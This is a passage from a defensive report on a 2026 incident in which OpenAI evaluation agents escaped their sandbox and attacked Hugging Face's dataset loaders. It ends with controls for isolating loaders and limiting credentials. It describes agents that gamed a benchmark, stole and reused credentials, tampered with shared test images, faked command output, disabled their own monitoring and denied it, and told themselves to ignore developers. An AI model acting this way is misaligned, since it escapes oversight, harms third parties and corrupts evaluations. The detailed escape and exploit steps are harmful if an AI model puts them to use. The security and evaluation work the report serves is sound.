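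There is no published evidence that anyone altered the models that teams downloaded from the hub that weekend. A team that had recorded a hash of a model's files before 11 July could compare it with the hash of the files it downloaded.

### How the public account changed

The story took six weeks to come out, and the early versions were wrong or incomplete on points that matter to defenders.

| Date | Publisher | How the agents got in | Who was responsible |
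| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Two code execution paths, a loader for remote code and a template injection | An autonomous agent system using an unknown model |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | File disclosure through HDF5, then template injection | An OpenAI agent |
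| 28 July | OpenAI | Names Artifactory as the way out of the sandbox | The pre-release model was a research prototype |
| 26 August | OpenAI | As on 27 July, with a second HDF5 weakness | Mainly the research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol |

The correction of 27 July affects which defences are relevant. The first step of the attack needed no Python code in the dataset and no code execution, so a library that no longer runs dataset scripts would not have prevented it. Someone who read only the first statement could conclude otherwise, believing that the attack began with such a script. The relevant defences are refusing external references and limiting which files the loader can read.

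Some commentary still repeats the older account. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, for example, describes two code execution flaws, as Hugging Face had earlier. Elastic's account, written after the timeline appeared, gives the corrected sequence. Anyone using this incident to review their own pipeline should check which version their source used.

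In its first statement, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without safeguards. Either way, the company assumed that a hostile person was behind the agents, which was natural because nobody had reported a case like this before.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public statement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data.

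On 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. It told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection between its agents and the intrusion on 21 July.

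The attribution is unusually strong because Hugging Face and OpenAI had separately collected the same credentials and addresses, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Investigators of cyberattacks often have to rely on attackers' habits and circumstantial clues.

It took longer to establish which models were involved. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote of a combination of models "including" the two it described, and Forlini noted that the wording left room for others. The August report names two. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not rule out a small contribution from other models. A third OpenAI model broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after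 the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but it is the model that customers can use. One of its agents repeated the template attack on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Other Sol agents read rows from private datasets. All of these agents ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product could cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the level in the test setup. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on an evaluation it designed with the incident in mind. The evaluation covers a model that is trying to pass a test, not one that a person deliberately steers towards an attack.

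### Answers or scoring rules

All the investigators agree that the agents wanted to pass the test. They differ over what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

In its timeline, Hugging Face infers that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. Its August report still describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and it calls this reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

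METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the two organizations, the agents' motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored more than stealing answers.

The investigators had better evidence on this point than Hugging Face because they could see the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' runs, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and the records were long, so they had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. The reviewing agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR disclosed this and found no sign that the model had misled it, but could not rule out the possibility.

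Some of OpenAI's own figures support METR's reading. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An answer file is of little use to an agent whose task has no answer, so such an agent could pass only by finding out what the scoring program accepts. The five datasets that the agents opened don't show whether they wanted answers or scoring information, since files connected with a benchmark may contain either or both. The hundreds of agents involved probably weren't all after the same thing, but METR's conclusion concerns only the main motive.

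If agents were mostly looking for solutions, people who run benchmarks could remove the reason to break in by taking answer files off shared servers. If agents were looking for information about scoring, old results, evaluation code and records of earlier runs are also targets.

Descriptions of the agents' conduct also differ. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had done what it was asked, by cheating. This usefully corrects stories about a rebellion, but it overstates how closely the agent followed its instructions. The task was to attack a particular program inside the test, and nobody had asked for an attack on another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, which seems more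 accurate.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who helped write the timeline, saw signs of caution. He told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This is reassuring only about those requests, since the agents also created containers in Hugging Face's clusters and edited its private code.

### An ordinary flaw

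Several security writers think the attention to AI has obscured a routine failure. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* argues that systems that let a stranger's dataset run code have been a documented danger since 2024, and that this one behaved as expected. Forkast attributes the breach to two structural weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed dataset settings, and says AI safeguards had little to do with it. Elastic calls the attackers' path "familiar": untrusted content, a compromised worker, stolen credentials, and movement between clusters.

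The evidence for this view is strong. Template injection is an old type of flaw with hundreds of known examples, the HDF5 feature worked as documented, and users had published the 14 tokens themselves. A person with the same knowledge could have carried out each step. If the loader had rejected external references and evaluated templates safely, neither way in would have worked for a person or an agent.

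Horatau (2026) makes a similar case about OpenAI in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, arguing that the incident was a failure of security operations and not a demonstration of what AI can do. OpenAI placed models that it had trained to find vulnerabilities in an environment where every agent could reach a shared service with network access. Security engineers have known for decades to expect sandboxes to fail and to prepare for it.

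This last step is less convincing. A badly designed sandbox explains why capable agents could get out, but they still had to find unknown flaws in commercial software, which most programs in a weak sandbox never do. The sandbox's poor design therefore doesn't rule out that the agents were unusually capable.

### A new kind of attacker

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, describes it as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack and stresses that no human directed it.

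These claims depend on the words "known" and "documented". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The intrusion may therefore have been only the first that anyone noticed and reported. The companies also had something to gain from the description. Being breached by an unprecedented attacker looks better for Hugging Face than being breached through a template, and OpenAI may prefer a story about powerful models to one about a poorly isolated test.

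Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) suggests the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, as a precedent, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the American law used against the worm's author. The comparison works well for responsibility but is weaker on technical grounds. The worm's author wrote its methods of spreading, while OpenAI's staff set a goal and removed some safeguards but did not choose Hugging Face as a target or write the attack.

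The agents' speed was striking, especially in the early stage of the intrusion. About 19 hours after an agent found the tokens, a worker was returning private files, and within another half day the agents had found and used a second, unrelated flaw in the same loader. They did this over a weekend, against a production service whose operators knew that strangers would send it hostile files. Their later move from one machine to control of the network in 13 hours is better known but less impressive, since skilled human intruders have also done this in less than a day.

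OpenAI presented the incident as evidence that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. That may be true of the first flaw, but it is harder to support for the second, because the agents had the worker's code by then. They also had a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that they used a substantial amount of it just to reach the internet. Few attackers could have paid for the same effort in July 2026.

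The intrusion was new mostly in the amount of searching involved. The HDF5 flaw required knowledge of an obscure feature of a scientific file format, and the template flaw required knowledge of a rarely used option in a storage library. Hugging Face writes that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can try and the speed at which they replace the ones that fail. Unusual loader features used to have some protection because hardly anyone would take the trouble to examine them. In this case hundreds of agents did, and although most of their attempts failed, the failures had almost no consequences for them.

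The two readings lead to different decisions for a pipeline's owner. The ordinary flaw determines what to repair, and the repairs would be the same whoever had found it. The new attacker affects how soon to make them and which can still wait. In June 2026, a team could have defended leaving external references or dataset templates enabled on the grounds that nobody was likely to exploit them, but that choice would be hard to defend now.

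## What a compromised loader could do to the training and testing of other models

Every model learns from files that a loader opened, and most test scores also depend on such files. An agent that takes over a loader might therefore be able to change what another model learns or how well it appears to perform. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents completed the early steps of such an attack, but nobody has shown that an agent altered another model's training run.

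### The argument in four steps

1. An agent gains code execution in a loader.
2. It obtains credentials from the loader's machine.
3. It uses them to change something that another model's pipeline relies on.
4. Nobody notices the change before the pipeline uses it.

The first two steps happened in the opposite order at Hugging Face, where the agents obtained production credentials through file disclosure before they could run any code. According to OpenAI, an agent posted these credentials to the agents' shared message board within half an hour, and agents in other test runs then used them. A loader protected only against code execution could still expose its credentials through file disclosure.

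The evidence for the third step is mixed. At Hugging Face, the agents held tokens that could write to public repositories, and they changed private code in a draft that was never merged or released. METR found that the agent responsible had presented the draft as temporary network diagnostics. The agents came closer to other models' tests inside OpenAI's own research environment, but they got in through the package service, not a dataset loader. No published case traces a compromised loader through to an altered pipeline, so the link between them is an inference, though a reasonable one wherever the loader's machine holds write credentials.

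The fourth step depends on who is monitoring the agents. Hugging Face cut the agents off within days. OpenAI had earlier warnings but did not fully act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, its on-call staff traced a suspicious network scan to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for.

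Monitoring can also be a target. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Reviewers can also fail to recognise malicious changes. When METR used an AI agent to summarise the disguised change to Hugging Face's code, the summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

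### The substituted benchmark image

The closest published case to a tampered pipeline involves a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Benchmarks such as ExploitGym and CyberGym use these images to set up the software that an agent must attack. OpenAI's test machines fetched the images through the package service, which kept copies in a shared cache.

Starting on 9 July, a research-model agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in that cache. Other agents had placed their own image in an outside account, and the package service fetched it but stored it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any later job that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version and run it automatically.

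According to OpenAI, the agent was trying to make its own target restart from the substituted image, which would have given it control of the target and let it complete its task. It was not trying to disrupt other tests, but a shared cache doesn't separate one job's images from another's, so the substitution could have affected unrelated jobs.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the image. METR reports that agents built altered versions of many test targets that were easier to break into and stored them in the cache, but METR never saw the cache deliver one to a test. Some agents tried to crash their own targets to force a reload. METR thinks the plan may never have been workable, because a restarted target might not have loaded from that cache.

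This is strong evidence that agents will tamper with shared test infrastructure and can partly succeed, but weak evidence about the consequences, because nothing ran. A useful check is for each job to record the hash of the image it actually received and compare it with one that the benchmark's creators published elsewhere. Recording only the image's name would not have revealed the tampering.

A second case, ten days later, may have gone further. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent took control of a live CyberGym challenge on 19 July and replaced the programs that answered connections to it. From 17:00, agents controlled test endpoints that other agents were connecting to, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs 37 minutes later. The timeline does not record whether any other agent's result changed, so those results should not count towards a score.

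### Leaked test answers

The agents completed almost the whole chain for leaked benchmark files. On 12 July, they forged a token with signing material taken from Hugging Face's production systems and used the token to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. They also took a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset.

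METR describes CyberGym as very similar to ExploitGym, with many shared tasks, so a leak from one can affect the other. OpenAI has not reported that any model trained on the copied files or scored higher because of them. A model would learn nothing from the encrypted parts if a training job collected them. Unencrypted rows are riskier, because people who gather training data often download public datasets in bulk, and a model trained on a test question and its answer may repeat the answer from memory.

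In an ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out from public information how the benchmark generates its flags. They could then calculate the correct flag for any task, which was simpler than taking answers from the answer files and would have worked even if those files had been private.

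The way to check for leaked answers depends on the kind of answer. If a program generates the flags from a secret value, the test's owner can change the secret and rerun the test. Answers that a model memorised or calculated from the old secret will then fail, while a working attack on the target will still succeed. For ordinary questions, the owner can write new ones of similar difficulty and look for a drop in the score. Authors can also put a unique phrase in their private files and search training data for it. The owner may be able to detect copying from the private dataset's access logs, but can't tell from them who used the copy.

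### False scores

A score can be wrong even if no answers leak. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it.

The paper that introduced ExploitGym describes a scorer that checks both whether the flag is correct and how the agent obtained it. The agents concentrated on the scorer because they assumed that OpenAI's version did the same, but it checked only whether the flag was correct. OpenAI reports that most agents on the message board already had the correct flag, and that their further work did not improve their scores.

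It is not known how many did. METR did not examine the agents' final submissions, and it believes something stopped many of the most active agents before they submitted. The July run is therefore a poor measure of either model's ability.

The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR reviewed, an agent made a command appear to return something other than its real result. All of these were small, obvious tests, and METR found no case of an agent using the technique to fake a solution, but it warns that better forgeries would be harder to find.

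OpenAI's report says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. The difference matters to anyone who uses transcripts to detect cheating. The safest record is made by a machine the agent cannot access, which logs each command as it runs.

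Several other checks can reveal a false score. The scorer can run on a separate machine that starts from a clean copy of the target and repeats the agent's attack there. A person can read a random sample of the successful attempts, paying extra attention to tasks that the model solved suspiciously fast. The most telling check is to include tasks that nobody can solve, because any success reported on them must be false.

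### What 22 points can do to a decision

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. A model that solved all of the other 700 would score 78%. Leaked answers could supply the remaining 22 percentage points.

The effect is larger for a weaker model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can solve 500 tasks without help and its developer applies strict safeguards to any model that scores 75% or more.

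| Invented example | Correct answers | Score | Above the 75% threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leaked answers | 500 | 55.7% | No |
| Leaked answers to the 198 unsolved tasks | 698 | 77.7% | Yes |
| Leaked answers to all the tasks | 898 | 100% | Yes |

The score in the middle row looks believable. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, although its real ability had not changed.

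If the answers to a test of dangerous abilities leak into training, the model can seem more dangerous than it is, which leads to too much caution. The developer might delay a release or pay for safeguards that the model doesn't need yet. That costs money but harms nobody directly. But if the leaked answers are for a test that a model must pass before release, such as one that measures whether it refuses harmful requests, they could get an unsafe model approved.

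Inflated scores can also hide that a new model is much more capable than the old one. If both reach 100% by cheating, a rule that calls for extra testing when a model does clearly better than the last one would not apply. If the developer discovers the cheating and throws out the results, it has to decide about the new model without them or wait for another test.

Breaking down the results by task reveals the cheating. Without cheating, a model should score close to zero on the 198 unsolved tasks, so success on many of them needs an explanation. A new model might be the first to solve some that are merely hard, but experts can review every success because there are so few tasks.

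The 78% ceiling is uncertain. According to METR, the people who built the benchmark estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, more than OpenAI's 198, and would put the ceiling for intended solutions between 60% and 70%. If the estimate is right, models have produced correct flags for at least 71 tasks that can't be solved as intended. Some of those models may have found a different flaw in the target, which is a real skill but not the one being tested. Others may have cheated, since OpenAI's grader would have accepted the flag either way. The estimate may also be too high. A developer that wants to use this benchmark for a threshold should first determine which tasks can be solved as intended, and report scores on those tasks separately.

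### Altered training data or weights

Interference with the training and testing of other models would be the most serious of the harms, but it has the least evidence. The closest finding from July is that the agents could have written to public repositories that other people use for training. Hugging Face found no sign that they had, and its check is still the main published evidence on this. METR did not investigate whether the research model had produced training data for other models, because that was outside its agreed scope.

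OpenAI was concerned about possible inherited problems, so on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also plans to improve its filtering of synthetic data (training examples written by a model) to catch material that could pass on bad behaviour. Neither step implies that OpenAI found altered data.

Later disclosures don't fill the gap. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes further incidents that OpenAI published in September. In one, agents in separate training samples used the package service to exchange requests and answers. That could distort training, because a grader may reward a model for an answer that another agent supplied. In another, an unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it used to keep track of its work, telling itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI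 found 27 such summaries. A model that edits its own notes during training comes close to altering its training material, but this one didn't change another model's data or any model's weights.

Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary, so it could withhold some cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Because so many are still under investigation and more cases may emerge, the lack of a confirmed case is only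 moderately reassuring.

Reading a sample of the training data is a poor way to find tampering. Suppose an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents, the number from the study described earlier, among 10 million others. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Comparing every file's hash with the one recorded when the team accepted the data finds any change made since then. The same comparison works for saved weights if the training job recorded their hash as it wrote them and stored it where the loader cannot write.

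Checking file hashes will not detect changes that the loader makes to the examples in memory after the check. If a team suspects its loader, it can process the same files on a clean machine with a fresh installation and compare the resulting rows with the original loader's output. If the rows differ, the team has to treat any model trained on the original loader's output as suspect.

### Stolen credentials

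Credential theft is the best documented of the four harms, and it can lead to the other three. The agents used stolen credentials to move through Hugging Face's systems.

Agents can also use credentials that earlier agents stole. On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. OpenAI had not stopped the service or the test by then. This is a published example of one model's break-in changing what another model could do during its evaluation.

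The same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including keys for the package service and its security monitoring tool. An agent with such keys might be able to change build systems or interfere with the records that would reveal the change, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents managed either.

Logs of credential use are the main check. A dataset worker's token should appear only from the worker's own address, during its jobs, and for the few actions those jobs need. Use from anywhere else is a warning sign, even if each request looks normal. Owners can also plant decoy credentials that no legitimate program would use, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems.

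### How training can reward break-ins

OpenAI traces part of the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If the grader checks only the final result, a model that reaches it by a shortcut gets the same score as one that does the task properly.

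OpenAI gives two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the test setup that exposed the original program, copied the program into its answer and received a high reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more permissions than it needed, took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

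The second task was broken, and OpenAI says such faults are hard to avoid at the scale it trains. A broken task gives a persistent agent a reason to examine everything around it, and a reward if it finds a workaround. In May, for example, agents that lacked files for their training tasks began leaving each other notes in the package service. Agents with impossible ExploitGym tasks did much the same in July.

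OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model and found that the agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

This supports OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and it did not report a comparison run in which such shortcuts went unrewarded. The agents were also becoming more capable as they trained, which might be why they probed more. Still, the agents did receive the rewards, and reinforcement learning is designed to increase rewarded behaviour.

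Training tasks also use loaders. If an agent can get a better score by exploiting a weak loader, training may teach it to look for weak loaders elsewhere. This can happen even if no attacker has altered the training data. OpenAI has not described a case involving a dataset loader, but its examples involve the same kind of fault, in which a supporting program had more access than the task required.

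As a remedy, OpenAI is building graders that assess how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does, and that reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also plans to train agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. Cotra told Axios that relying on better-secured test environments alone would be a "losing battle" while agents keep the same motivations and become more capable.

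### The hundredfold reduction

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that the instructions and tooling of its commercial products could cut such attacks more than a hundredfold. The baseline was the simpler instructions it uses for research models.

This is encouraging because it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how people deploy a model. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the usual one. It has not published the underlying rates or the number of attempts. It also says it tested ChatGPT in one place and Codex, its coding tool, in another. The instructions and the tooling changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

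The finding applies least to tests of hacking skill, the work that caused the incident, because these tests deliberately leave out the usual safeguards. Training runs also need agents to explore.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredth of that is about seven, and a single agent found the 14 tokens and then the first way into the dataset workers. The real number might be lower, because most of the 700 joined only after others had shown them how, and a smaller group would have recruited fewer. It might also be higher in a larger test. An evaluation team that runs thousands of agents should therefore plan for at least one to attack the loader, whatever instructions it gives them.

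## Isolating loaders, limiting credentials and responding to an intrusion

A harmful file will eventually get past the checks on formats, repository code and templates, because scanners miss some of these files and attackers sometimes find flaws before a library's developers do. A pipeline's owner should therefore plan for a loader that is already running an attacker's code, and limit what that code can read, change and contact.

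The July 2026 intrusion is good evidence that such limits work. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) lists things the agents tried and failed to do once inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's permissions blocked 84 operations on stored credentials and keys. The hub's main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so the agents never reached it. Neither limit depended on anyone noticing the attack. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, but it took the list from Hugging Face's own timeline.

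### A disposable environment for conversion

An owner can open an outside file, such as a pickle file or a dataset in a risky format, on one machine and use its contents on another.

1. A small download program fetches one exact revision and records its hash. It has network access and perhaps a read-only token, but it never opens the file.
2. A temporary machine receives a copy of the file. It has no network connection and no credentials. It loads the file and writes a safetensors or Parquet version to an empty folder.
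3. The owner deletes that machine, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.
4. A second clean machine reads the new file with an up-to-date library, checks the arrays or rows, and copies the file to storage that jobs can read but not change.

The last step is easy to skip, but it matters because code that ran during the conversion could have written anything to the output folder, including another pickle file with a .safetensors extension.

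Conversion takes extra storage and usually a few minutes, but a team only has to do it once per revision. The larger burden is the time an engineer spends when a model won't convert. Conversion can't protect against a model that needs its author's Python code every time it runs, so the job that runs it needs to be isolated instead.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let code in one container take over the whole machine. OpenAI records that on 19 July, agents in its own systems noticed that the kernel had a publicly known flaw, adapted a published attack, and took control of the machine running a package service container. At Hugging Face, no policy stopped the agents from creating a container with access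 to the host machine's files, so they created one and didn't need a kernel flaw.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker also has to break the software that simulates the hardware. This makes escape much harder, but a virtual machine alone is not enough. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents each gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, it got out through the package service.

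Virtual machines start more slowly than containers and need memory for their own operating systems. Graphics processors need extra setup and may have to serve one virtual machine at a time. OpenAI's report gives no figures for these overheads, which depend heavily on the workload. As a hypothetical example, if a fresh virtual machine added five seconds to each job, the delay would be negligible for a four-hour evaluation, but a preview service that opens 100,000 datasets a day would use about 139 machine-hours a day on startup. The service could keep started machines in reserve, but it should discard each one after handling a single uploader's files, because otherwise malicious code in one upload could attack the next.

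A container without network access is reasonable for safetensors and Parquet files that a team has chosen itself. The team should use a virtual machine for pickles, remote code and anything that strangers can upload to an automated service.

### Network access

A loader whose files are already on the disk rarely needs a network connection. Blocking its network access prevents code inside the loader from sending anything out or fetching further instructions. However, many libraries download missing files while they load a model, and those loads will fail without a connection, so someone has to list every required file in advance. A failed load can also show the team that a custom model's code tried to contact another computer.

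A sandbox that blocks web traffic may still let data out by other routes. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that ChatGPT's code-execution sandbox blocked web requests but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address. The security company Check Point showed that these queries could carry data into and out of the sandbox. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it. A team should test its isolation from inside the sandbox, and the tests should include DNS queries and connections to neighbouring machines.

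Some loaders seem to need a network connection. Hugging Face's workers had to fetch datasets from the hub, and the agents' control program used this access to collect new instructions from a public dataset there every five seconds and upload the results to the same place. A rule that let workers contact only the hub would have allowed both. The workers could have done without even that connection if a separate program had fetched each dataset and passed it to them.

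Network rules also don't restrict access to local files. Hugging Face's loader refused to fetch data from outside addresses, and Elastic notes that the agents switched to local files after this check blocked them. The loader needs an equally strict rule for files that lets it read little beyond its own code and the dataset it is processing.

### A package service as a way out

Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service, accepted requests from the isolated test machines and fetched packages from the internet for them. A flaw in a service that connects to both the test machines and the internet can link the two, however well each machine is isolated. Sharing the service made this worse, because many workloads used it with the same credential and the agents could also leave one another messages through it.

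OpenAI first tried to repair the service. It took a compromised copy offline on 5 July, started a rebuilt one the next day, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service by another route. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. With that many flaws in one product, fixing only the ones that agents had already used was unlikely to be enough.

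A safer arrangement is to install packages before the job starts, or to provide a read-only folder of approved packages that someone fills from outside the isolated environment. Neither option gives the job a service that fetches things on request. However, a researcher who needs another package has to wait for a new image, and both options can change what a test measures if finding and installing tools is part of the task. A team that needs a live service could start a separate copy for each run, forbid writing to it and delete it afterwards. This would stop runs from sharing messages but would still leave a possible way out of the isolated environment.

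The same problem can arise with web caches, log collectors and experiment trackers. Any service that both the isolated job and the outside world can reach is a possible exit.

### Credentials outside the loader

Hugging Face first lost a set of credentials stored in a worker's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Environment variables are convenient, but any code in the program can read them, and the agents showed that a file disclosure flaw can also expose them.

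A pipeline can avoid this by doing the work that requires credentials in separate programs. The downloader holds a read token, the uploader holds a write token and starts only after the job has finished, and the loader holds neither. This requires splitting up a script that used to do everything, and it makes live progress charts harder because the job has to write its measurements to a file for another program to send.

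A process may also have access to credentials that nobody deliberately gave it. Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where a machine can retrieve information about itself, including temporary credentials. Hugging Face's workers could reach this service, and the agents used it to obtain the identity of the underlying machine, which had more permissions than the worker. Kubernetes, the software that manages the company's clusters, also gives each container a token by default. An owner should turn this off for loaders that don't need to contact the cluster.

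trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an AI-drafted analysis that a person reviewed, warns that blocking the metadata service can break some features of Amazon's storage driver. A common form of the block also doesn't cover programs that use the host machine's own network. trackr.live recommends trying the change on a development cluster first.

Delinea may be overrating a block on the metadata service, which it considers the most valuable single change in the whole chain. According to OpenAI, an agent used a worker's own Kubernetes token to read the credential that gave access to other clusters, and the block would not have removed that token.

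### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Where a process does need a credential, the owner can limit what the credential permits, how long it lasts and where it works. An attacker can do little with a stolen token that can only read one dataset, from one machine, for an hour.

In July, an agent posted Hugging Face's credentials on the shared message board 26 minutes after a worker disclosed them. Amazon's temporary credentials can last as little as 15 minutes, according to Delinea, so a 15-minute credential issued at the moment of the theft would have expired before the post. Short lifetimes would have made the message board much less useful, though they don't help against an attacker who still controls the process and can request another credential.

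Several of Hugging Face's credentials gave access to too much. One stored object held 136 keys, and anyone permitted to read it got all of them. One key for the company's private network let the agents enrol devices 181 times. An internal connector used the same administrator credential on many clusters, which gave the agents control of two of them within a second. Splitting such credentials means there are more to issue, renew and track, but it also makes an investigation easier because each one identifies the system that used it.

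A signing key needs stricter protection than a token because anyone who holds the key can make new tokens. According to trackr.live, encrypting the stored key would not have helped Hugging Face, since the cluster decrypts it for anyone with permission to read it. A better design keeps the key inside a separate signing service that never releases it. The service must also check what it signs, or an intruder could send it forged tokens and receive valid signatures. With this design, every signature requires a network request, and no one can issue tokens while the service is down.

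A training run that lasts three weeks has to renew short-lived credentials many times, and one failed renewal can interrupt it. The simplest solution is often to copy the data to local storage at the start, so that the run needs no credentials until it publishes its results.

### Test answers and scores

To protect an evaluation's answers and scores, the machine that loads the model should receive the questions without the answers and return only the model's responses. A separate scorer should hold the answers and write the scores to storage that the first machine can't reach. The scorer should treat responses as untrusted text and, if it has to run code the model wrote, use another disposable virtual machine.

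Agents under test may also try to tamper with the logs, as METR found in July, so the record of a run should come from outside the machine under test.

Separation slows debugging because a developer can no longer see the question, the response and the answer in one place. Separation is hardest in tests where the model works on a live target, because the target and the scorer have to exchange information. A channel that carries only a submitted answer is easier to defend than a shared folder or network.

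### Controls matched to the July intrusion

The table lists published stages of the attack and the control that would have been most effective against each. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts, because nobody has rerun the attack with the controls in place.

| Stage of the intrusion | Control | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents reach the internet through the package service | Packages installed in advance, with no live service | Closes this way out |
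| Agents upload datasets with exposed user tokens | Short-lived tokens limited to one repository | Small, since an attacker could open a new account |
| A worker returns private files through an HDF5 reference | Refusal of outside references, and a loader that can read only the dataset | Stops the disclosure |
| The same files reveal production credentials | No credentials in the loader's process | Leaves little worth stealing |
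| A template runs code on a worker | Restricted template evaluation, with a disposable virtual machine as backup | Stops the code, or confines it to one machine |
| Workers collect instructions from a public dataset | No network access for the worker | Cuts this channel |
| Workers obtain the machine's identity from cloud metadata | Blocked metadata access | Closes this route, though others remained |
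| Agents create a container that can reach the host's files | A cluster policy that rejects such containers | Stops this step |
| One read exposes 136 keys | Separate storage and permissions for each service | Limits the loss to a few keys |
| One connector credential opens many clusters | A separate credential for each cluster | Limits the loss to one cluster |
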